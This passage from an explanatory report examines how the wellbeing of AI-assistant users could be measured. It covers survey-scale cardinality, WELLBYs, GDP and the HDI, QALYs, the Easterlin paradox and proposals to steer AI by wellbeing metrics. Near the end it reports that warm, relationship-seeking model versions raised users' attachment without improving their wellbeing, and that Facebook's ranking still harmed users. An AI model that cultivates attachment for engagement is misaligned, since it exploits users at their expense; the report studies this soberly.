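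To find out why, the researchers showed the models fake research papers that linked, for example, hearing unicorn voices to higher life satisfaction and having a dinosaur companion to lower satisfaction. Three of the four models also adjusted their predictions for similar things the papers had not mentioned, such as hearing fairies whisper. The researchers concluded that the models rely on similar wording instead of understanding. The experiment is weak evidence for this, since a person who believed the unicorn paper might reasonably draw the same conclusion about fairies. The errors about real countries are more worrying. When the researchers told Claude that life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa, its predictions there improved but remained too high, and its predictions for Latin America changed too. The published version, *Simulating human well-being with large language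 models* (2025), warns against using such predictions in place of people's own reports.

Those were small or older models. In September 2026, Powdthavee gave similar descriptions to six newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. All six correctly predicted that people with higher incomes would be more satisfied, though they slightly overestimated the difference. They also predicted that answers would vary most among the poorest people. But the predictions varied less than people's real answers, by 24% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and by 53% to 60% for the others. Some narrowing is normal, because a description alone gives little basis for predicting very different scores for two similar people, and ordinary regressions narrowed the range too. The models often predicted the wrong number of very dissatisfied people, which matters to a company that wants to know how many of its users are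 struggling.

People's own words are much more informative than a list of their characteristics. *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures* reports that language models can use people's written answers to predict their scores on rating scales almost as accurately as is theoretically possible. With this method, people answer in words instead of numbers, but someone still has to ask them the question. Ruth has already written the assistant hundreds of messages, but they are mostly about her former partner and mostly from around midnight, so they may contain little about her job, her sister or her mornings.

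## Whether survey numbers can be added and compared

Suppose the company can make only one of two changes to its assistant. The first would raise the life satisfaction of 1,000 users from 7 to an average of 7.1 for a year. The second would raise 30 users from 3 to 6 for a year. Nobody loses from either, so ranking each person's situations before and after isn't enough to decide which change is better. A learner could multiply the number of users by their average gain, which gives 100 points for the first change and 90 for the second. These totals are meaningful only if a point is the same amount of satisfaction wherever it falls on the scale and whoever reports it.

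### What a ranking leaves out

A scale is ordinal if its numbers show only an order, like finishing places in a race, which don't show whether the winner was ahead by a second or a minute. A scale is cardinal if equal differences between its numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is cardinal because a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as big as a rise from 20 to 30. Researchers can replace the numbers on an ordinal scale with any others in the same order, such as 1, 2 and 50 for 1, 2 and 3, without losing information. On a cardinal scale, they can only move the zero or change the size of the unit.

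Two cardinal scales can still use different units, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. *The Comparability of Subjective Scales* examines whether ratings are "cardinally comparable", meaning that a one-point change represents the same size of change for different people and at different times. A learner that only adds up gains needs comparable units, but it doesn't need everyone's scale to have the same zero. If Ruth always scores herself two points too low, her rise from 4 to 5 is still a one-point gain. But a learner designed to help whoever is worst off could choose her by mistake.

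Economists once assumed they could compare one person's wellbeing with another's. Plant recounts that Bentham and others wanted governments to maximise the sum of happiness, and that Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that economists could predict behaviour from stable preferences alone, without measuring anyone's wellbeing or comparing it with anyone else's. Stable preferences are enough to predict what Ruth will buy, but they don't help a company decide whose problem to fix first.

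### Reversing an average by renumbering the answers

Many happiness surveys offer three answers, "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy", which researchers code as 1, 2 and 3. Here are two invented groups:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Mean, coded 1, 2, 3 | Mean, coded 1, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 0% | 50% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Group B | 10% | 90% | 0% | 1.9 | 2.8 |

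With the usual codes, group A is happier on average. But the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" might be twice as big as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". In that case the codes should be 1, 3 and 4, and the same answers would make group B happier on average.

Carsten Schröder and Shlomo Yitzhaki argued in 2017 that this problem affects real research. They made 48 comparisons of men's and women's average life satisfaction in a German survey, and found that some recoding could reverse the result in all but one.

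Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, give a simple test for when a reversal is possible. It uses the share of each group at or below each answer. In group A, 50% are at or below answer 1 and 50% are at or below answer 2. In group B, the figures are 10% and 100%. A group's mean is the top code minus each step multiplied by the share of people who fall short of it, so

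mean of A − mean of B = (0.1 − 0.5) × first step + (1 − 0.5) × second step.

The two terms have opposite signs because group B has fewer people at both the bottom and the top. The order therefore reverses once the first step is more than 1.25 times the second.

Now take a group C, in which 10% answer 1, 40% answer 2 and 50% answer 3. A smaller share of group C than of group A answers 1, and the same share answers 1 or 2. Group C therefore has the higher average, however large the steps between answers are. In general, no recoding can reverse the order of two groups if, for every answer, the share of one group at or below that answer is no larger than the other group's share.

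Bond and Lang (2019) also point out in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that people who give the same answer may not be equally happy. "Very happy" covers everything from slightly better than "pretty happy" to bliss. Even group C could be less happy than group A if its "very happy" members only just qualify.

Researchers often deal with this by assuming that happiness follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and estimating each group's mean and spread. Bond and Lang show that the resulting order is secure only if the spreads are exactly equal. Suppose one group has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while another has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The second group is less happy on average but has more people at the very top. If true happiness grows exponentially along the scale, as e^(ch), a group with mean μ and standard deviation σ has an average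 happiness of

e^(cμ + c²σ²/2).

The second group overtakes the first once c exceeds about 0.45, when each unit is about 1.6 times as large as the one before. Bond and Lang find that a similar choice, between two shapes of distribution, determines whether American men have become happier relative to women.

One solution is to compare medians, since the person in the middle stays in the middle under any recoding that keeps the answers in the same order. But a median doesn't show how much anyone else gained, so it doesn't help with adding up benefits.

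### How uneven are the steps?

Kaiser and Vendrik accept that reversals are possible but think most require implausible scales. In American surveys from 1973 to 2006, the shares of "not too happy" and "very happy" people both fell as national income grew. Average happiness fell slightly with the usual codes. To turn this into a rise, the gap between "not too happy" and "pretty happy" would have to be more than 2.11 times the gap between "pretty happy" and "very happy", and no recoding made the rise statistically significant. Bond and Lang got a significant rise by letting happiness vary among people who gave the same answer, but they needed a ratio of about 9.5. Kaiser and Vendrik call such reversals speculative because a survey doesn't record that variation.

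They also argue that people treat the steps of a scale as roughly equal in size. In the 1980s, Bernard van Praag and colleagues asked people to match ages to five labels, from "young" to "old", and the participants divided adult life into intervals of about 15 years. Kaiser and Oswald found that the likelihood of leaving a job falls in nearly a straight line as satisfaction ratings rise. This also supports the view, at least if the urge to leave rises evenly with dissatisfaction.

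Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked people directly. In an online survey, 1,127 British and American adults rated their life satisfaction, then positioned the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line to show how far apart they had taken them to be. The markers started in random places, so that the layout wouldn't suggest an answer. The researchers measured how uneven each person's steps were:

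C = standard deviation of the steps / largest possible standard deviation.

C is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step takes up the whole scale. The average C was 0.17 after the researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the task and corrected for those who hadn't moved the markers far enough. About 36% of people said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few had a C above 0.5. Other methods mostly gave averages between 0.12 and 0.17. One of them compared people's ratings of their own height, from 0 to 10, with their height in centimetres.

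These figures help to judge which reversals are plausible. On a scale with three answers, C is the difference between the two steps divided by their sum. The reversal of groups A and B needs a C of only 0.11, so it is plausible. The American reversal needs 0.36, about twice the average, so it is less plausible, though Kaiser and Vendrik think people may use such short scales less evenly than longer ones.

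Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated 28,522 results from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. For about 60% of them, some recoding could reverse the direction of the result, but recodings with a C of up to 0.20 could do this for only about 25%. Such mild recodings reversed almost none of the papers' statistically significant main findings. A learner can therefore be fairly confident that unemployment lowers people's life satisfaction.

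The learner can be much less confident about how bad unemployment is. In American data, someone on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed, if all the steps on the survey scale are equal. If C can be as high as 0.20, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. A learner relies on these relative sizes when it trades one benefit against another.

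A C of 0.17 is also larger than it sounds. On a scale from 0 to 10, it means that the step sizes have a standard deviation of about half the average step. The company's second change comes out ahead of the first if the steps between 3 and 6 are, on average, just over 11% larger than the step from 7 to 8. The unevenness seems to vary from person to person without much pattern, so some of it should cancel out across 1,000 users, but much less across 30, and none for Ruth alone.

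### Correcting for how people use the scale

Even if the steps between points on a scale are equal for each person, one person's steps could be larger than another's. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured such differences with calibration questions, which have the same true answer for everybody. For example, they showed people circles in different shades and asked them to rate how dark each one was from 0 to 100. If two people rate the same circle differently, they are probably using the numbers differently.

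In an older method, people rate the lives of imaginary characters. Critics point out that people may feel more or less sympathy for a character, or fill in missing details from their own lives. These problems are less likely with a shaded circle.

The researchers put 18 calibration questions, some of each kind, to 3,358 online workers. Apart from random error, each person's answers were close to a straight-line function of everybody else's. Two numbers therefore describe how someone uses the scale: a "shifter", which moves all their answers up or down, and a "stretcher", which spreads them out or squeezes them together:

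person's answer = shifter + stretcher × average person's answer.

Suppose most people rate two circles at 30 and 70, but Ruth rates them at 40 and 60. Her ratings are half of theirs plus 25, so her stretcher is 0.5 and her shifter is 25. If she rates her life in the same way, a rise from 50 to 55 on her scale equals a rise of 10 points on most people's scale. A learner that didn't adjust her ratings would give her gains half the weight they should have.

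People who gave higher numbers to the calibration questions tended to give higher numbers to their own lives. Correcting for this had little effect on how life satisfaction varied with characteristics such as age and income, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. This seems to be because people use the scale more similarly around the typical answer for life satisfaction than around the one for anxiety. The correction had a much larger effect on inequality. Variation in wellbeing between people fell by more than half once the researchers removed both differences in scale use and random error. Many of the users who look worst off in the company's data may just be people who score everything low or who answered on a bad day.

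The method works better for groups than for individuals. With so few calibration questions, a corrected score for one person would be biased and noisy, so Benjamin and colleagues correct averages and correlations instead. General habits with numbers also account for only about three-fifths of the differences in scale use. The rest depends on the topic, and questions about circles can't measure how someone uses numbers for life satisfaction in particular.

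Some ways of answering survey questions don't fit the straight-line formula. Barrington-Leigh (2024) studied people who use only a few favourite numbers on the scale, such as 0, 5 and 10. People with less education do this more often, which has led researchers to underestimate how much education and income contribute to life satisfaction.

Calibration shows how people report what they perceive, but not how strongly they feel. Ruth and her sister might rate every circle identically even if Ruth's best days were far better than anything her sister had ever felt. A developer who treats their corrected scores as equal assumes that people with similar bodies and brains have a similar range of feeling. This seems reasonable, but the survey hasn't tested it.

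### When the scale moves

People can also change how they use a scale. Suppose Ruth rates her life at 5 this year and again next year, although by then she has got over her partner and found a better job. She may be no more satisfied, because she now expects more from life, which economists call the hedonic treadmill. Or she may be more satisfied but now give a lower score to the same level of satisfaction, which is known as rescaling. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, say no study has conclusively separated the two, and they work out what would follow if rescaling were the explanation.

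In their model, the score someone reports is

reported score = (satisfaction − k) / d,

where satisfaction is measured in the units of the original scale, k is how far the scale has shifted and d is how much it has stretched. If Ruth's satisfaction is 8 and the scale has shifted up by 2, she reports 6. If the scale has stretched by 10% instead, she reports 7.3.

Prati and Senik estimate these changes from people's memories. Next year, Ruth could also say where she thinks she stood this year. If she says 3, what she used to call a 5 is now a 3, and she is more satisfied even though her score hasn't changed. If the whole scale has shifted, her satisfaction has risen to 5 + (5 − 3) = 7 on the old scale. If the bottom has stayed fixed and the scale has stretched, it has risen to 5 × 5/3 ≈ 8.3. We can't tell from her answers which happened, so the size of the improvement remains uncertain.

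The correction changes some well-known results. Ukrainians reported about the same average life satisfaction in 2023 as in 2018, but the corrected figures show a substantial fall after the Russian invasion. Having a child is associated with lower satisfaction before the correction and higher satisfaction after it. Life events also explain 1.5 to 2 times as much of the variation between people after the correction.

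All this depends on memory. Prati and Senik allow for people misremembering their past satisfaction, but assume that the average error is the same no matter how far back people are remembering. Lucas pointed out that people remember their feelings partly through beliefs about how such situations usually feel, so the evidence from life events may be weaker than it looks. If memories are biased in this way, life events would explain the corrected scores better even if nobody had rescaled. Similarly, a Ukrainian might remember life before the invasion as better than it felt at the time.

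Drift matters less if the company compares Ruth with similar people who didn't use the assistant, as long as both groups change their scales by the same amount. The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, lists as an open question whether people who receive a treatment use scales differently from people who don't. An assistant that discusses Ruth's feelings with her every night seems quite likely to change what she means by a 5.

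### The WELLBY

Governments have started adding up life satisfaction scores despite these difficulties. Their unit, the WELLBY (wellbeing-adjusted life year), is one point of life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. Raising Ruth's score by 2 points for six months produces one WELLBY, and so does raising ten people's scores by a tenth of a point for a year.

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) tells British officials to value a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. If a trial finds that a programme raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the benefit is

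0.2 × £13,000 = £2,600

per participant in each year. The lower end of the range is meant to fit the value officials already put on a year of good health, and the upper end comes from research on what people would pay for more life satisfaction. Parkes, a researcher at the London School of Economics, gives the current value as £15,920 in 2024 prices and proposes a separate unit for children.

The guidance describes a study for the water company Anglian Water that compared the life satisfaction of customers whose homes had flooded with that of customers whose homes had not. Sewage flooding inside a home cost £145,220 per property when valued in WELLBYs, compared with £101,500 in an earlier stated preference survey. The Treasury suggests the figures differ partly because the first comes from people who had been through a flood and the second from people asked about reducing the risk of one.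 The WELLBY figure may also include the effects of other differences between the households.

New Zealand's Treasury includes WELLBYs in CBAx, its standard tool for assessing budget proposals, and Carnegie UK (2026) wants governments across the UK to adopt a similar approach. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether the British guidance would be updated, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, gave no date (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

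The Treasury acknowledges that these sums assume the steps on the scale are even, so that going from 3 to 4 is worth as much as going from 7 to 8, and that a point is worth the same for everybody. Kaiser and Lepinteur's results suggest that the first assumption is close enough to true for large groups. The second looks weaker, given how much people differ in how widely they spread their answers across the scale. It may do little harm when a policy affects a broad mix of people, but it could do more when a learner is choosing between two individuals.

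To value a policy that saves lives in WELLBYs, officials must also decide which score is no better than being dead. Frijters and Krekel (2022) report that people are indifferent between living on and not living at a score of about 2, whereas the UK Treasury uses 1. The choice matters more for people with low scores. An extra year of life for someone at 8 is worth 6 WELLBYs on the first figure and 7 on the second, but for someone at 3 it is worth 1 or 2, so using the Treasury's figure doubles the value of saving that person. Either figure also implies that anyone who scores below it would be better off dead, and few governments would want to act on that.

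Adding up WELLBYs is also a moral choice. Plant points out that how much each person's wellbeing changes is a question of fact, but how to combine those changes to judge which outcome is better is a question of value. At £13,000 a WELLBY, the company's first change is worth £1.3 million and its second £1.17 million. Someone who thinks gains to people who are badly off matter more could accept both figures and still choose the second change.

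## What institutions record: income, health and national indicators

Governments have to ask people about their life satisfaction to measure it, but tax offices, hospitals and registrars of deaths routinely collect information about nearly everyone. Some of these records go back more than a century, so researchers can compare generations. The records are also hard to distort out of politeness, since an employer reports the same salary whatever the employee thinks of the job.

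The records leave out whatever institutions don't need to know. Ruth's doctor knows about her insomnia because she made an appointment, but there is no record of the insomnia of someone who sleeps just as badly and tells nobody. Ruth's evenings with her sister aren't recorded either. The entries themselves can also be hard to interpret. Ruth's medical record would get longer if the assistant persuaded her to see a doctor, but also if it made her ill.

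### GDP and its critics

The most influential official number is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a period, excluding goods used up in making other goods. Economists designed it to measure economic activity. Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of American national income, told Congress in 1934 that one could infer very little about a nation's welfare from such a figure, according to the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP*. Governments came to treat it as a measure of welfare anyway. They had some reason to, since growth pays for hospitals and schools, and the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026) says growth has indirectly lengthened lives and reduced infant deaths.

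GDP omits most of what people do for each other without payment. It rises by $100 if Ruth pays a therapist $100 to listen to her, but doesn't change if her sister listens for free. Her breakup probably raised GDP slightly, because a second household needs its own fridge. GDP also counts the timber from a felled forest without subtracting the loss of the forest, and it largely omits free digital services.

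Average income also doesn't show who gets the money. Suppose nine people earn $20,000 each and a tenth person earns $220,000, for an average of $40,000. If the tenth person gains $100,000 and the others lose $5,000 each, the average rises to $45,500, even though nine of the ten people are poorer.

In 2009 a commission set up by the French president and led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi urged governments to shift their attention from production to people's wellbeing. It recommended looking at household income and its distribution, health, education, social connections, and people's own reports of their satisfaction and feelings. It also recommended separate figures for present wellbeing and for whether that wellbeing can last, because combining them would be as unhelpful as a dial that added a car's speed to the fuel left in its tank.

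In May 2026, the UN group, which included Stiglitz, proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators, nearly half of them from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The indicators include household disposable income, healthy life expectancy, homicides, life satisfaction and the share of people who felt lonely for much of the previous day. Several of these come from surveys, so official statistics still have some of the problems of asking people questions.

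A dashboard can't show whether a country is better off overall when incomes rise and loneliness gets worse. The group therefore wanted a headline number as well, but its members could not agree on one, and they describe two possibilities. One adjusts household income up or down according to how equally it is distributed. The other also reduces the result when health, air quality or something else falls below a benchmark, so someone has to decide how large each penalty should be.

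Governments also disagree about this. Some want no headline number, some want a few, and others want a single index (United Nations, 2026). Talks resumed in November 2026 under Spain and Malaysia, and should lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. The data will need work whatever governments decide. Statistical offices publish GDP every quarter, but several of the group's indicators arrive two to four years late, by which time Ruth may have a new partner and a different assistant.

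### Capabilities and the Human Development Index

Sen had objected for decades to judging lives by either income or satisfaction. Someone who uses a wheelchair may need much more money than others to get around as easily, so equal incomes can leave people with very unequal lives. Satisfaction can mislead because people get used to deprivation. Sen proposed asking what people are able to do and be. He calls what they actually do or are, such as taking part in local life or being well fed, "functionings". Their "capability" is the range of functionings they could achieve if they chose to.

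His standard example compares someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. Both are hungry, but only the person fasting could eat. This difference matters to anyone who counts freedom as part of a good life, but it is hard to find in records, which mostly show what people did. If Ruth's phone records show that she called nobody all week, she may have wanted some peace or had nobody to call.

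Sen declined to fix a list of the capabilities that matter, preferring to leave the choice to public discussion. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum published a list of ten. Health economists based the ICECAP-A questionnaire on Sen's approach, so it asks people what they are able to do.

The best-known official measure that draws on Sen's ideas is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq launched at the UN in 1990. Sen at first thought a single number was too crude, but Haq persuaded him that only another crude number could compete with GDP.

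The index gives each country a score from 0 to 1 for health, education and income. For health, a life expectancy of 20 years scores 0 and one of 85 scores 1. The income score uses logarithms, so an extra $1,000 counts for more in a poor country than in a rich one. The HDI is the geometric mean of the three scores, which means multiplying them and taking the cube root. For a country that scores 0.9 for health and 0.6 for both education and income,

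HDI = (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6)^(1/3) = 0.324^(1/3) ≈ 0.69.

An ordinary average would give 0.70. The gap between the ordinary average and the geometric mean is much larger when a country's scores are very uneven. Scores of 1, 1 and 0.1 also average 0.70, but their geometric mean is only 0.46. The UN switched from the ordinary average to the geometric mean in 2010 so that doing well on one component would no longer fully compensate for doing badly on another.

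The formula gives the three components equal weight, and this can decide which country comes out ahead. A second country that scores 0.7 on everything has an HDI of 0.70 and beats the first. If health counted for half and the other two for a quarter each, the first country would score

0.9^0.5 × 0.6^0.25 × 0.6^0.25 ≈ 0.73,

and would win. Both countries' records are the same in either case. The UN group calls equal weights "essentially arbitrary".

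The HDI formula also puts an implicit monetary value on a year of life. In a country with a life expectancy of 60 and an average income of $1,000, one more year of life expectancy offsets a fall in average income of about $55 a year. In a country with a life expectancy of 80 and an average income of $50,000, it offsets a fall of about $4,840, nearly ninety times as much. The economist Martin Ravallion has criticised the index for trade-offs like these. The UN presumably didn't choose these values deliberately, but anyone who uses the index to choose between policies accepts them.

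A learner could try to get the weights from data, for example with a statistical method that gives more weight to indicators that vary together. The UN group warns that this only hides the value judgement, because varying together doesn't make indicators more important. Experts could choose the weights, but the result would depend on which experts. Weights could also come from the public's stated preferences, as in Benjamin and colleagues' index, with the difficulties those preferences bring.

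### Healthy people imagining illness

Health services compare very different benefits every day, such as a new hip for one patient and an extra year of life for another. Many of them use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, on which the WELLBY is modelled. A year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. A treatment that raises someone's quality of life from 0.6 to 0.8 for five years therefore produces

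5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 1 QALY.

Researchers often get these quality weights in two stages. Patients complete a questionnaire such as the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Members of the public, most of them fairly healthy, then say how bad they think different combinations of problems would be. In one method, the time trade-off, they compare ten years in poor health with a shorter life in full health. Someone who thinks seven healthy years would be just as good gives the poor state of health a weight of 0.7.

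A QALY therefore partly reflects stated preferences, usually those of people other than the patient. The main objection is that healthy people misjudge what illness is like, because they tend to picture the shock of becoming ill and forget how much people adapt. In a 1978 study by David Sackett and George Torrance, the public gave life on kidney dialysis a weight of 0.39, while dialysis patients gave it 0.56. Jason Riis and colleagues later prompted dialysis patients and healthy people to record their moods through the day, and found little difference between the two groups, although the healthy people had expected a large one.

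The public's weights make a cure look more valuable than the patients' weights do, and survival less valuable. Giving a dialysis patient a year of full health instead of a year on dialysis gains 0.61 QALYs on the public's figure but only 0.44 on the patients'. Keeping the patient alive on dialysis for another year gains 0.39 QALYs on the public's figure and 0.56 on the patients'. Disability campaigners object particularly to the lower value placed on survival, because it means that saving a disabled person's life produces fewer QALYs than saving someone else's.

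Healthy people exaggerate some conditions more than others. Paul Dolan and Robert Metcalfe compared the public's imagined trade-offs with the life satisfaction of people who had the problems. They found that anxiety and depression reduced life satisfaction far more, relative to trouble with walking, than the trade-offs implied. QALYs may therefore underestimate what Ruth would gain from feeling less depressed. The EQ-5D also has no separate question about sleep.

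Using patients' own valuations would not solve the problem, since some patients may have adapted to their condition in the way Sen described. Defenders of the usual method add that the public pays for the health service and should have a say in its priorities. That is a good reason to let the public influence government spending, but a much weaker reason for a learner to believe the public about what dialysis is like.

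### Does happiness rise with income?

A learner can't rely on tax records in place of surveys, because income and reported happiness don't always move together. At any one time, richer people report more satisfaction than poorer people in the same country, and people in rich countries report more than people in poor ones. But in 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that Americans had become much richer since the 1940s without becoming noticeably happier, a mismatch known as the Easterlin paradox.

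Easterlin's explanation was that people judge their incomes by comparing them with other people's. A pay rise puts Ruth ahead of her colleagues only if they don't all get one too. If he was right, a learner that measured its success by its users' incomes could overestimate how much it had helped them. For example, an assistant that coached every candidate for the same promotion would count the winner's higher income as a success, though the other candidates might be more disappointed than before.

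Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the paradox in 2008. They found that satisfaction rose with income about as steeply between countries as within them, which would be surprising if only comparisons with neighbours mattered. They also found that many countries had become more satisfied as their economies grew, though they accepted that the United States was an exception. In Japan, which had been a famous case of growth without rising happiness, they showed that the survey questions had changed and that satisfaction had risen during periods when the wording stayed the same.

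Easterlin and colleagues replied in 2010 that this confused short-term changes with long-term ones. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so it moves with the economy over a few years. They studied 37 countries over periods of at least about a decade and found no significant relationship between how fast a country's economy grew and how much happier its people became. Critics can answer that some of these periods were still too short.

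The effect of economic growth on reported wellbeing is hard to detect partly because it is expected to be small. Stevenson and Wolfers's comparisons suggest that doubling a country's income goes with a rise of about a quarter of a standard deviation, or roughly half a point on a 0-to-10 scale. A country that grows one percentage point a year faster than another for 12 years ends up about 13% richer. Its average score should then rise by only about 0.09 points more, and adding a question earlier in the survey could easily hide that difference.

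People may also have changed what they mean by a given satisfaction score. When Prati and Senik corrected American answers for this rescaling, they found that satisfaction had risen substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s. That would resolve much of the American puzzle if people remembered their past satisfaction accurately.

Neither side's evidence supports using growth as a stand-in for reported happiness over a few years. If Easterlin is right, growth adds nothing lasting, and if Stevenson and Wolfers are right, it adds so little in a year that other events can outweigh it. Income is more useful for identifying who is likely to be struggling now.

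### From a national average to one person

National figures are even less use for judging one product. Suppose an assistant raises the life satisfaction of a million users by 0.1 points in a country of 50 million adults. The national average rises by 0.002. A survey of 100,000 people has a standard error of about

2.2 / √100,000 ≈ 0.007,

so the random error in the survey is more than three times the size of the effect. If only Ruth benefits, and she gains two whole points, the average rises by 0.00000004.

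A larger change would still have no clear cause, because wages, rents and the news also change in the same year. Group averages can also show the opposite pattern to individuals. In 1950 the sociologist William Robinson showed that American states with more immigrants had lower illiteracy, with a correlation of −0.53. Among individuals, immigrants were somewhat more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country (0.12), but they had tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate. Similarly, average satisfaction could be higher in countries where more people use AI assistants, even if the assistants made their users less satisfied.

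Records about individuals avoid some of these problems. The company could offer its assistant to a random half of the people who wanted it and, with everyone's permission, compare the two halves' sick leave and prescriptions a year later. This would be a good after-the-fact check, because the assistant can't easily improve pharmacy records through persuasion. But it would measure only the average effect, which could be good even if the assistant had harmed Ruth.

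### Proposals to steer AI by such indicators

Some researchers nevertheless want companies to manage AI systems using the kinds of indicators that governments collect. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) proposes that a company involve the community its system affects and choose a wellbeing metric. The company would use the metric to judge the team that runs the system, to train the algorithm, or both, then check the results and revise the metric. Judging the team matters because managers can make changes that no algorithm would, such as replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one.

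A ranking algorithm also needs a score for every post it might show, and statistical offices don't measure how a single post affects an indicator like life expectancy. The Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, a shorter version of the proposal, therefore adds a step in which the company finds a proxy that covers only the people its system affects and that it can estimate for each possible output. For a platform that assigns work to drivers or couriers, this could be how much their income varies from week to week. That seems one of the more practical suggestions, since the platform already knows what it pays them.

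Stray's main example is Facebook. In 2018 the company told its product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content, citing research that linked active use of social media to wellbeing and passive scrolling to envy. It asked a panel of thousands of users which interactions they had found meaningful, trained a model to predict them, and ranked posts partly by the predictions. Related changes to its video recommendations cut time spent on Facebook by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day, so the company was willing to give up some engagement. But Facebook published no evaluation of whether anyone was better off. *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* notes that internal documents leaked three years later showed that many features still harmed users.

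Facebook's metric recorded what users said about particular interactions, so it was also very different from a community or national indicator. Stray himself calls it far from a holistic measure of wellbeing. YouTube has similarly trained its recommendations partly on surveys of whether users were satisfied with particular videos.

The engineering association IEEE has published a standard, IEEE 7010, that sets out a procedure for using broader indicators. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who helped to write the standard, describe it in *IEEE 7010*. It covers twelve domains, including health, work, community, government and satisfaction with life. A company first asks users and other affected people what its system might do to them, then picks suitable indicators from established sources. It collects data before and after people use the system, and also from similar people who don't use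 it. It then changes the system in response and repeats the process.

Ruth's company could follow most of this. It might track loneliness, sleep and life satisfaction, and it would have to interview people like Ruth's sister as well as Ruth. Even with a comparison group, people who choose to use an assistant may differ from those who don't in ways the company can't see. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that tracing a change to one product is difficult. They also say that national indicators may need adapting, because a product may affect far fewer people. Some of the evidence that made the original question trustworthy doesn't apply to an adapted one. IEEE 7010 is a recommended practice, so companies don't have to follow it.

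In 2020 there were no case studies of anyone using the standard. IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative*, which continues the work, is still developing metrics and inviting pilot projects, and it lists no completed assessments. *Challenging social media threats using collective well-being-aware recommendation algorithms* goes further and proposes a recommender that would maximise a long-term measure of collective wellbeing. Among deployed systems, the survey-based training at Facebook and YouTube comes closest, but neither company trained its system on community or national indicators.

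Someone would also have to choose the indicators. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* warns that a metric can look objective while removing political decisions from democratic control, and recommends involving the people affected. One method is to show them pairs of posts that differ in some quality, such as how informative they are, and ask which should rank higher. This works for a feed, but it is harder to see how a company would ask a billion people to weigh loneliness against income. The members of the UN group had a year to discuss such weights and did not agree on them.

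## Studies that record several kinds of evidence on the same people

Ruth's star ratings could rise while she grows lonelier, and the company would notice only if it recorded both. Several research teams have recorded more than one kind of evidence about the same users of AI assistants. In most of these studies, the researchers randomly assigned which version of an assistant people got, or how long they went without one. A difference between the groups therefore probably comes from the assistant rather than from the sort of person who chooses to use it.

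### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience (the pleasure people get from it) from wanting it (the drive to seek it out or continue it). The two usually occur together, but not always. Parfit's addict is an extreme case, since every morning he wants an injection that he doesn't enjoy. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a friendly AI could produce a milder version of this gap between wanting and liking.

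The researchers trained a "steering vector" for the language model Llama-3.1-70B, a pattern of numbers that they could add to the model's internal activity. Adding it made the model behave as if it wanted a relationship. It joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and confided in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They created five versions this way, from very warm to very cold. They preferred this method to written instructions because users can't easily override it through conversation.

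In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed emotional and personal topics, and others discussed government policy. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later. Nearly 90% of each group finished.

After every conversation, people in the main trial rated the AI from 0 to 100. At first they found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was only 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation, or about 3 points over the month. Ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per conversation, which accounts for slightly more than half of the narrowing.

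People didn't find the warm versions any more helpful. The average difference was 0.22 points out of 100, and it stayed much the same all month. Two companies running the same trial could therefore disagree about which version was better if one asked how engaging the AI was and the other asked how helpful it was.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week, the researchers asked people how sad they felt when the conversations ended. People who used the warm versions were about 6 points sadder, and sadness rose in every group, by an average of 1.9 points a week, somewhat faster with the warmer versions. People also felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed. Ratings of feeling understood were 10 points higher for the warm versions but fell by 1.7 points a week across all groups, again faster with the warmer versions. Excitement also fades in human relationships, as the researchers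 acknowledge, but people in those relationships usually come to understand each other better.

The relationship-seeking versions also made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, but four weeks of conversations had no discernible benefit for their psychosocial health.

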